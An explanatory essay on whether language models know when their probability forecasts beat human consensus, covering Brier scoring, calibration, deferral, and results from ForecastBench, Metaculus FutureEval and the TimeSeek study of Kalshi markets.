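# Do language models know where their judgment beats human consensus?

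## What would it mean for a model to know that it beats human consensus?

Language models can put a probability on a future event, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, who will win an election or whether a central bank will cut interest rates. Many of these questions already have a human consensus, a single answer that summarises many people's judgments. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) begins with an example in which a prediction market puts the chance of a US Federal Reserve rate cut at 70% and a language model puts it at 55%. Before the Fed meets, someone has to decide how much weight to give the model's forecast.

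It would help to know whether the model or the market usually does better, but it would help more if the model could tell, for each question, whether its answer deserves more trust than the market's. An estimate of this, made before the outcome is known, is a comparative self-assessment. Forecasting is the natural place to study it, because the outcome eventually settles who was right and benchmarks such as ForecastBench already score models and people on the same questions. Here, a model "believes" 55% if it gives that probability when asked, and it "knows" where it is better than the market if its advance estimates of this match the results.

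### The consensus, and why it is hard to beat

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. A price of 70 cents can therefore be read as the traders' joint estimate that the event has a 70% chance of happening. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which such prices closely matched how often events happened and often beat polls and expert panels. The price is still an imperfect summary, because it weights opinions by money and because fees or a shortage of trading partners can keep it from reflecting what traders think.

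Participants on forecasting platforms don't bet money. Each enters a probability, and the platform reports the crowd median, the middle value, which one extreme forecast barely moves. An expert panel is smaller. An organiser picks people for their knowledge of a subject, asks each of them the same question, often only once, and reports the panel's median. These differences matter when someone announces that a model has beaten "the humans", because a panel median from last spring is much easier to beat than a market price from this morning.

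All three gain from the same arithmetic. Suppose three economists predict inflation of 2%, 5% and 8%, and it turns out to be 4%. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their mean forecast is 5%, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 6 equals the spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from their own mean (9, 0 and 9). *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) restates the general rule, Page's diversity prediction theorem: the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the diversity, or spread, of the guesses. The rule also holds for probabilities, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. It applies to the mean, not the median, but the choice hardly mattered in the contests that paper examined, where the median was more accurate 50.4% of the time.

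So a crowd's average forecast is at least as accurate as its average member. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that it can be much more accurate when individual errors fall on both sides of the truth. This is a weaker claim than the popular idea of crowd wisdom. If everyone errs in the same direction, so does the crowd. More diversity may not help either, because people who disagree more may also be less accurate individually. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) found no significant correlation between diversity and the crowd's error. Across almost 10,000 forecast experiments on economic indicators in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the crowd rarely beat all of its members, and it beat most of them less than 70% of the time.

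On a typical question, some individuals do better than the crowd, but it is hard to identify them beforehand. A model that could identify the questions on which it beats the crowd would have solved a version of that problem.

Averaging probabilities also produces forecasts that are too close to 50%, even when every individual forecast is sound, as *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes. For example, if two forecasters start at 50% and each finds independent, equally strong evidence that moves them to 70%, someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%, but the mean and the median both stay at 70%. A model could therefore beat a crowd just by moving the crowd's forecast further from 50%, without knowing anything the crowd does not.

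### Keeping score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, with lower scores better. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.64. Answering 0.5 to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula also adds the error on the opposite outcome, which doubles every number, so two published scores may not be on the same scale.)

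Squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is t and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q² = t(1 − t) + (q − t)²

The term t(1 − t) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (q − t)² is the penalty for missing the true probability, and it is zero only when q equals t. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call any rule with this property strictly proper, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) treats the Brier rule, with its squared-distance penalty, as the standard example.

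The Brier skill score can be used to compare a model with a consensus. It is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the consensus's. If the model scores 0.18 and the consensus 0.20, the skill score is 0.10, meaning the model's error is a tenth lower. If the model scores 0.25 instead, the skill score is −0.25, meaning its error is a quarter higher. Both must have answered the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. As Gneiting and Raftery point out for weather, some places and seasons are easier to predict, so a forecaster who works on those will score better without being more skilled.

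Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still differ in accuracy. Suppose that three of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another who says 0.6 for five of the events, including the three that happen, and 0 for the rest is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12.

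The second forecaster tells cases apart, which calibration does not measure. For a confidence signal, this ability is called discrimination, and researchers measure it by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn success had higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gets three answers right, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong, with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving all five confidences would worsen the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on their order.

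### Being right and being more right

"The model knows when it beats the crowd" can mean three different things. It can mean that the model is more accurate than the consensus on average. Tiwari and colleagues call the size of this gap the replacement advantage, meaning how much error falls when the model's answer replaces the consensus. It can also mean that the model knows when it is right, so that its confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. The third meaning, and the one at issue here, is that the model knows when it is *more* right than the consensus.

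Evidence for either of the others does not establish it. Average accuracy is a single number for a whole set of questions and picks out none of them. A model could even lose to the consensus overall and still identify the tenth of the questions where it wins, which would be a valuable skill. The more tempting mistake is to start from a model that knows when it is right. Consider 200 yes-or-no questions, half easy and half hard:

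| | Questions | Model right | Consensus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| Hard | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 155 | 147 |

If the model states 95% confidence on every easy question and 60% on every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75. But keeping the model's answer where it is confident and deferring to the consensus (using the consensus's answer instead) where it is not gives 95 + 50 = 145 right answers, fewer than either gets alone. Doing the reverse gives 97 + 60 = 157. The model correctly identified the easy questions, but they were easy for everyone, and its advantage over the consensus was on the hard questions, where it was less confident.

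The numbers are invented, but the general result is a theorem. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied systems in which one classifier can pass a case to another. The best rule passes a case on when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for passing it on. The first classifier's confidence is a good enough guide when this difference grows as that confidence falls. This happens, for instance, if the second classifier is equally reliable on every case. Confidence can fail as a guide when the second classifier is a specialist, strong on some cases and weak on others. It can also fail when some labels are noisy, because both classifiers are then guessing on those cases and passing them on gains nothing.

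The reliability of human consensus can vary between, for example, an election market with thousands of traders and a market where a dozen people bet on a minor court ruling. Some questions are also close to coin flips, so a model's low confidence on them is correct and gives no reason to prefer the crowd. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that learns to defer has to minimise the expert's errors along with its own, while one that only learns to abstain can ignore how well the expert would have done. When a system learns to defer, uncertainty should count towards deferring only where the expert handles it better.

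People have trouble with the same distinction. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate overestimation (thinking you scored higher than you did) from overplacement (thinking you did better relative to others than you did). On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores yet believe that others beat them, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores yet believe that they beat others. In one experiment Moore and Healy describe, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon put their chance of beating a fellow student at 6% on average, though the average should be about 50%. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to people knowing little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. Someone who expected 5 out of 10 and got 9 might guess 8 for themselves and 6 for the others, because they have less information about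 the others to move that guess away from 5.

A language model also has to estimate how well other people perform, and when it has no record of how they have done, it may judge them by stereotype. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models from the first half of 2024 to answer science questions as an expert, as a layman or as a randomly chosen person. The models gave higher confidence as the expert and lower confidence as the layman, though their accuracy was about the same in each role. The experiment only raises this possibility, because the models were playing other people rather than judging real crowds, and those models are now old.

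### How often and how much

Suppose the consensus gives probability g, and the model believes p. How much should the model expect to gain over the consensus? Put the model's own belief in place of the true chance in the formula for the expected score. Its own answer then has an expected score of p(1 − p), with no penalty, while the consensus has p(1 − p) + (g − p)². The difference is

expected advantage, by the model's own lights = (p − g)²

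If a model takes its own probability at face value, its expected gain over the consensus is the square of the difference between the two forecasts. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the forecasts differ. In the interest-rate case, with 55% against 70%, the expected gain is 0.15² = 0.0225. The estimate depends only on the size of the disagreement, not on the forecaster's skill. A model that assigns 0.99 because it misread a headline would still calculate a large expected gain over a market at 0.60.

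A model can expect a better average score than the consensus and still expect to be further from the outcome more often than not. If its probability p is above the consensus g, it is closer exactly when the event happens, which by its own estimate has probability p. If p is below g, it is closer when the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − p. A model at 55% against a market at 70% should therefore expect to be closer only 45% of the time.

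A model can forecast better than the consensus and still be further from the outcome on most questions. Suppose the consensus forecast is 0.10 and the model's is 0.20 on each of a hundred questions, and the true chance of each event is 0.20. About twenty of the events happen, and on those the squared error is 0.81 for the consensus and 0.64 for the model. On the other eighty or so, the model is further from the outcome, with a squared error of 0.04 against 0.01 for the consensus. The expected average error is 0.17 for the consensus and 0.16 for the model, which gives the model a skill score of about 0.06.

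If we swap the two forecasts but leave the true chance at 0.20, the model wins 80% of the questions even though its forecast is worse. Judging models by the share of questions they win therefore rewards them for pushing their forecasts for unlikely events towards zero.

The same problem affects tests of self-assessment. Tiwari and colleagues showed models both forecasts and asked for the probability that the model's own would have the lower squared error. A model can answer this question well without any special knowledge. Suppose every event has a true chance of 0.10 and the consensus is always 0.10. The model moves at random to 0.12 on half of the events and to 0.08 on the other half. It will be closer to the outcome than the consensus is 10% of the time when it has moved up and 90% of the time when it has moved down. If it predicts a win whenever it has moved down, it achieves an AUC of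 0.90, even though every one of its forecasts is farther from the true chance than the consensus is. Tiwari and colleagues caution that ranking questions by the chance of a win is not in general the best way to rank them by expected gain.

What would a useful answer rest on? If the true chance is t, the model's real expected advantage is

(g − t)² − (p − t)² = (p − g)(2t − p − g)

This is positive when t lies on the model's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. With the consensus at 0.10 and the model at 0.20, the model has the better forecast if the true chance is above 0.15, and the worse one if it is below. To expect a loss, a model that has said 0.20 must be able to conclude that the chance is really nearer 0.13. It can't conclude that from the 0.20 alone. The relevant evidence is what happened on earlier questions where the crowd said about 0.10 and the model about 0.20. If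 one in five of those events occurred, there is some reason to trust the model on the next such question, and if one in ten did, there is some reason to trust the crowd. Making this comparison requires knowing the crowd's past errors as well as the model's. Consistent with this, Tiwari and colleagues found that a score fitted to earlier outcomes predicted wins better (AUC 0.681) than the models' direct answers did (0.594).

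Such a record takes time to build. Gu and colleagues note that nobody can confirm an expected advantage on a single event, because the true probability is unobservable, and that only average scores over many events can be checked. In the 0.10 against 0.20 case, the gain averages 0.01 per question, but the result on any one question typically varies by about 0.08. Even a model whose forecasts all matched the true probabilities would need about 250 independent questions for its average gain to be two standard errors above zero.

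## How do models now compare with crowds, markets and superforecasters?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in tournaments, and more accurate than ordinary members of the public. Market prices are harder to beat, and no public leaderboard yet shows a system doing it convincingly.

Most of these systems are general-purpose language models inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model through a series of searches, collects several separate forecasts and combines them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimated in November that ChatGPT and Claude on their own were about six months behind the specialised systems.

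### ForecastBench and the July 2026 parity result

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, the Institute's president, gave that name to people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench opens a new round every two weeks and updates its scores every night as outcomes come in.

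Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a forecasting platform run by RAND. Some of these sites have no money at stake, so a "market price" is sometimes a crowd forecast. An entry's overall score is the plain average of its dataset and market scores.

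Forecasters answering the market questions can start from an earlier market price. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst who worked through the benchmark's code, notes in *The Copier Line* (2026) that the question set includes each market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters had these prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

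Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions in every round, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the squared error of the forecast. If a system forecasts 80%, the market price is 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the system did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

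Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 for both superforecasters and the best AI system, and about 0.138 for ordinary people.

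On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. The Institute tested whether Cassi's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

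None of these p-values is low enough to establish a difference, but that does not show the forecasters are equal. With a p-value of 0.14, a real deficit is quite plausible. The evidence that Cassi matches the superforecasters is stronger, because its score was also very close to theirs. Cassi had also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

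The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time, and that the results may change as more questions resolve. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the data fit parity better than an AI lead. Parity around now would be consistent with an earlier projection by the Institute. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, cites that projection as November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028).

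A new round of superforecasts would settle much of this, and the Institute planned one for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that the Institute was still gathering human forecasts. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people there, was still citing the July post as support for parity. The Institute does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

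The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with human professionals more directly. In its FutureEval tournaments, both answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus selects the professionals, called Pros, for their record on the platform and for explaining their forecasts clearly.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest held between January and April 2026, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each one and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period without seeing what the Pros had said.

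Metaculus then made a team from the ten best bots. It chose them by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky guesses on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The teams' head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

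where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 54% and the Pros 60%, the score is about −10.5. An average of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
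| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) |

The Pros won all six comparisons, but the last two were close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. Two equal teams would be expected to produce a result like this, but the width of the interval shows that it would also be common if either team were a few points better. The change from spring to summer is much too small to count as progress (p = 0.784). The bots narrowed the gap by almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026.

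In spring the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A bot team would have had to identify a minority of questions with large gains to know where it was better than the Pros.

Individual Pros have kept more of a lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. But the Pros had some advantage in this comparison, because each could read the other nine's forecasts before settling on an answer, while the bots worked alone. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten bots, presumably because weaker bots pulled the team's forecasts away from those of the better bots.

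Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. A simpler bot that Metaculus ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have placed 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but many participants in such contests answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* also ranks the bot 33rd among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

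AI systems did even better in the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville now thinks they are close, but compares the Cup to an exhibition match rather than a strict head-to-head test. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

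### One system, two standings

How well a system does can depend on whom it is compared with. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater built a system in which several agents search the news and forecast independently, a supervising agent investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction moves the final forecast away from 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.108 over two rounds against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median.

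The system was slightly less accurate than the market price on 1,610 questions from liquid prediction markets, which have enough trading for prices to respond quickly to news. But averaging its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

Both tests were mostly hindcasts, in which a model forecasts a past event using information that should predate it, so there is some risk that the answer leaked in. The Bridgewater team also ran the system on 64 live markets in August 2025 and found that it performed about as well as the market price, but acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to show which was better.

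Earlier systems were simpler. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues had a model retrieve news articles and weigh up several forecasts, and Schoenegger and colleagues pooled the forecasts of different models into a "silicon crowd". Alur and colleagues found that letting agents decide what to search for next worked far better than the fixed searches of earlier work, and that averaging the separate forecasts worked better than asking a model to weigh them up.

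### Is the human side of the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the July announcement within about a week in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

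The July result compares the AI of 2026 with people who had the tools of 2024. The Institute concedes that the age of this human baseline is a weakness. A new round could well raise the human score, partly because forecasters now use AI too. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

FutureEval largely avoids both of Good Judgment's objections, because its Pros make new forecasts every season and can talk to each other. The bots have almost caught up there too. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That fairly described the first four contests, but the gaps in 2026 were only 1.25 and 0.26 points.

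The superforecasters worked alone, but they still had some of the advantage of a group because ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts, which cancels some individual errors. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update thought this was unfair to the models, since it compared a single model with a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

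Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data behind them, while ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. This limits how far the parity result extends, but it does not suggest that the humans were at a particular disadvantage on the questions they answered.

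The last objection is that the AI systems may just be copying the market. The Institute itself had reported that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment adds a test by the *Financial Times* on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. For one decision, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But the Fed sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions, and many of those were easy to predict by the time of the meeting.

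### What copying the price would earn

ForecastBench's scoring makes it possible to calculate how well a pure copier would do. To turn the adjusted scores on market questions into an index, the benchmark adds back the average squared error of the price over all its market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + 0.0769))

Anyone who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The price in the question set was ten days older and about 0.0076 less accurate, so copying it would score 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. Superforecasters were 4.67 points above that line, at 75.6, and Cassi was 5.67 above, at 76.6. Copying the price therefore cannot by itself explain Cassi's result, even if the system looked up a newer price than the one it was given. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204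 were at or below the copier line.

The formula also explains why the superforecasters' index fell during 2026. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put them ahead of the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score was still −0.0173, but the markets' average error had risen by 37% as harder questions were added, which lowered everyone's index. Comparing index values from different months is therefore misleading.

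Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, some entries would seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the findings. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test's adjusted score subtracts the error of the due-date price, which was ten days newer. An entry could therefore improve slightly on the price it was shown and still count as worse than the market. Some of the 527 entries are also very weak, with Brier scores about 0.20 worse than the price, so the count is a poor guide to how the best systems perform.

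Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi, by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median, by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out weeks before. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The Institute singled out Cassi because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Dominus's test then reused many of the same questions, which would make it too easy to pass for a system that reached the top partly by luck.

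The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, since it covers only 57 market questions. On those, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill score of about 0.17. Dominus checked whether they had been lucky in their mix of questions and found that the mix made almost no difference (0.0006). Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) has since added a second case, with Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on the day before the November election, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. But its 16 races all took place on one day, so the same national swing could help or hurt many forecasts at once. About two-fifths of the gap came from Iowa alone, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market gave 43%.

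### How parity and failure to beat the price fit together

An AI system can match superforecasters without having been shown to beat the market. On market questions, Cassi's average adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, where lower is better and the due-date price scores zero by definition. The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is only 0.0047, and the 95% interval for Cassi's score runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055, so the data are too noisy to distinguish the two. Both lead the price by more than that, but neither lead is statistically significant after the test corrects for 527 attempts.

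The overall parity result also includes dataset questions, which make up half the score and have no market price for comparison. A system could do very well on those, forecast less accurately than the market price on market questions and still match the superforecasters overall. The AIA Forecaster's two standings differ for a similar reason. Its second test used only liquid-market questions, which Alur and colleagues considered much harder than ForecastBench's.

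Some startup founders say their AI systems already beat markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting one who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported large gains in the stock market. Alexander believes them, but they were describing their own products, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even if the accounts are accurate, they do not contradict the ForecastBench leaderboard. To appear there, a system has to answer at least 95% of the questions, and its score averages all of them. A trader can bet only where the price looks wrong, so a system with no average advantage over the market could still make money if it could identify the questions where it did have an advantage.

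## On which forecasting questions do models do better or worse than the consensus?

The market price is the most reliable clue so far to whether a model will beat the market on a question that hasn't settled. In three separate sets of questions, models do best against the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. Patterns by subject are much less consistent.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, 30 each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, finance, and science and technology. Half had less than $35,000 of trading, and the largest had $41.3 million. Ten models forecast every market at five points: just after it opened, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and just before it closed. At each point, they forecast once with web search and once without, for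 a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models did not see the market price, and the search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date.

With search, Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the market. Its Brier skill score was −0.068, meaning its error was about 7% higher than the market's. The other nine models scored between −0.214 and −0.615. All ten are around a year old, so these scores are probably out of date. The differences between kinds of question may last longer, since some of those differences also appeared in weaker models from 2024.

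### Prices near 50% and prices near certainty

Lee and colleagues sorted the forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The skill scores below are for models with search.

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models that beat the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 129 | +0.301 | +0.217 | 7 of 10 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | +0.074 | −0.001 | 2 of 10 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | −0.188 | −0.433 | 0 of 10 |
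| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | −0.692 | −1.069 | 0 of 10 |

We should expect some of this gradient. If a price is calibrated, its average squared error is the price times one minus the price, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. At 95%, even a forecaster who always knew the outcome could reduce that error by only 0.0475 per question. At 50%, the price does not indicate which outcome is more likely, so any forecaster with some relevant information and sensible calibration can improve on it.

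The skill score also makes the losses near certainty look larger than they are, because it divides by the market's error, which is tiny there. Assuming calibrated prices, Claude's score of +0.301 would mean an error about 0.075 lower than the market's per question at a price of 50%, while its −0.692 would mean an error about 0.033 higher at 95%. Its gains on the 129 toss-ups would then roughly cancel its losses on the 254 near-certain forecasts. Most of its overall deficit would come from prices of 10–30% or 70–90%, where it did moderately worse than the market on many questions.

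The same gradient appears on ForecastBench. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50% and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. The average gap in relative performance between the most and least certain groups was 0.035 in Brier score. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically indistinguishable from it, the gap was only 0.013. The pattern is therefore weaker for good systems than for average ones, perhaps because good systems lose less on near-certain questions.

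By the same rough conversion, Claude's gap in *TimeSeek* was about 0.11. One likely reason for the difference is that ForecastBench gives its forecasters an earlier market price, which keeps many of them from straying far when the answer is nearly settled. Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own baseline models with and without that price. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. So models' weakness on near-certain questions may be largely due to not having the price.

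Dominus also found that when the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's error rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. This finding is less useful for choosing questions, because nobody knows the market's error until the question resolves. It is also partly a selection effect, since almost any other forecaster will look good by comparison on questions where the market turned out to be badly wrong. Sorting by price avoids both problems, because the price is visible in advance.

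Halawi and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2024 when they tested selective forecasting, in which the system answers only the kinds of questions it tends to do well on. Their system did worse than the human crowd overall but slightly better when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. It also did better relative to the crowd early in a question's life and when its search had found at least five relevant articles. It did badly when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the underlying model to hedge.

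### When the model and the price disagree strongly

In *TimeSeek*, Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of 750 cases. How these cases turned out depended heavily on the price.

| Market price | Cases | Claude closer to the outcome | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 68 | 80.9% | +0.476 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 52 | 65.4% | +0.166 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% | −0.720 |

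The remaining 102 cases had prices of 10–30% or 70–90%, and Lee and colleagues give no separate result for them.

The percentages show how often the outcome fell on Claude's side of the market price. In the toss-ups, this would happen between 40% and 60% of the time if prices were calibrated. It happened 80.9% of the time, and the skill score confirms Claude's advantage, since its error was little more than half of the market's.

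In 81 cases, the market price was below 10% or above 90% and Claude's forecast differed from it by at least 20 points. Prices this close to 0% or 100% leave room for a gap that large in only one direction, so Claude always gave the unlikely outcome a better chance than the market did. That outcome happened in 16 of the 81 cases, compared with about eight at most if the prices had been calibrated. Claude seems to have picked out markets that were less certain than their prices implied, but then raised the probability of the unlikely outcome too far.

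Suppose the price is 5% and the true chance is 20%. A forecast of 20% would have beaten the price, with a skill score of about +0.12. A forecast would have to be about 59% to get a skill score as bad as −0.72. Claude's disagreement may have been a good reason to doubt the price but not a good reason to adopt Claude's forecast.

These groups are small, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The cases also overlap, because one market can appear up to five times. If Claude was right about a market that stayed near 50% for months, that could count as four or five wins. If all 68 cases were independent, the 95% range around 80.9% would be roughly 72% to 90%. If they were only as informative as 17 independent cases, the range would be roughly 62% to 100%, which is still better than the prices implied. Treating the near-certain cases as a quarter as many independent cases gives a range of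 about 2% to 37%, so the excess of unlikely outcomes could easily be luck.

The finding about strong disagreement also comes from only one model and one set of markets. It would be worth repeating on a larger set, because a disagreement near 50% is easy to spot and would give a simple rule for when to rely on a model.

### Early and late in a market's life

Just after the markets opened, four of the ten models with search beat the price: Claude Opus 4.5 (+0.167), Kimi K2.5 (+0.118), GPT-5.2 (+0.085) and Kimi K2 (+0.011). A quarter of the way through, only Claude Opus 4.5 beat it, at +0.059. From the halfway point on, no model did, and just before the close Claude Opus 4.5 scored −0.829.

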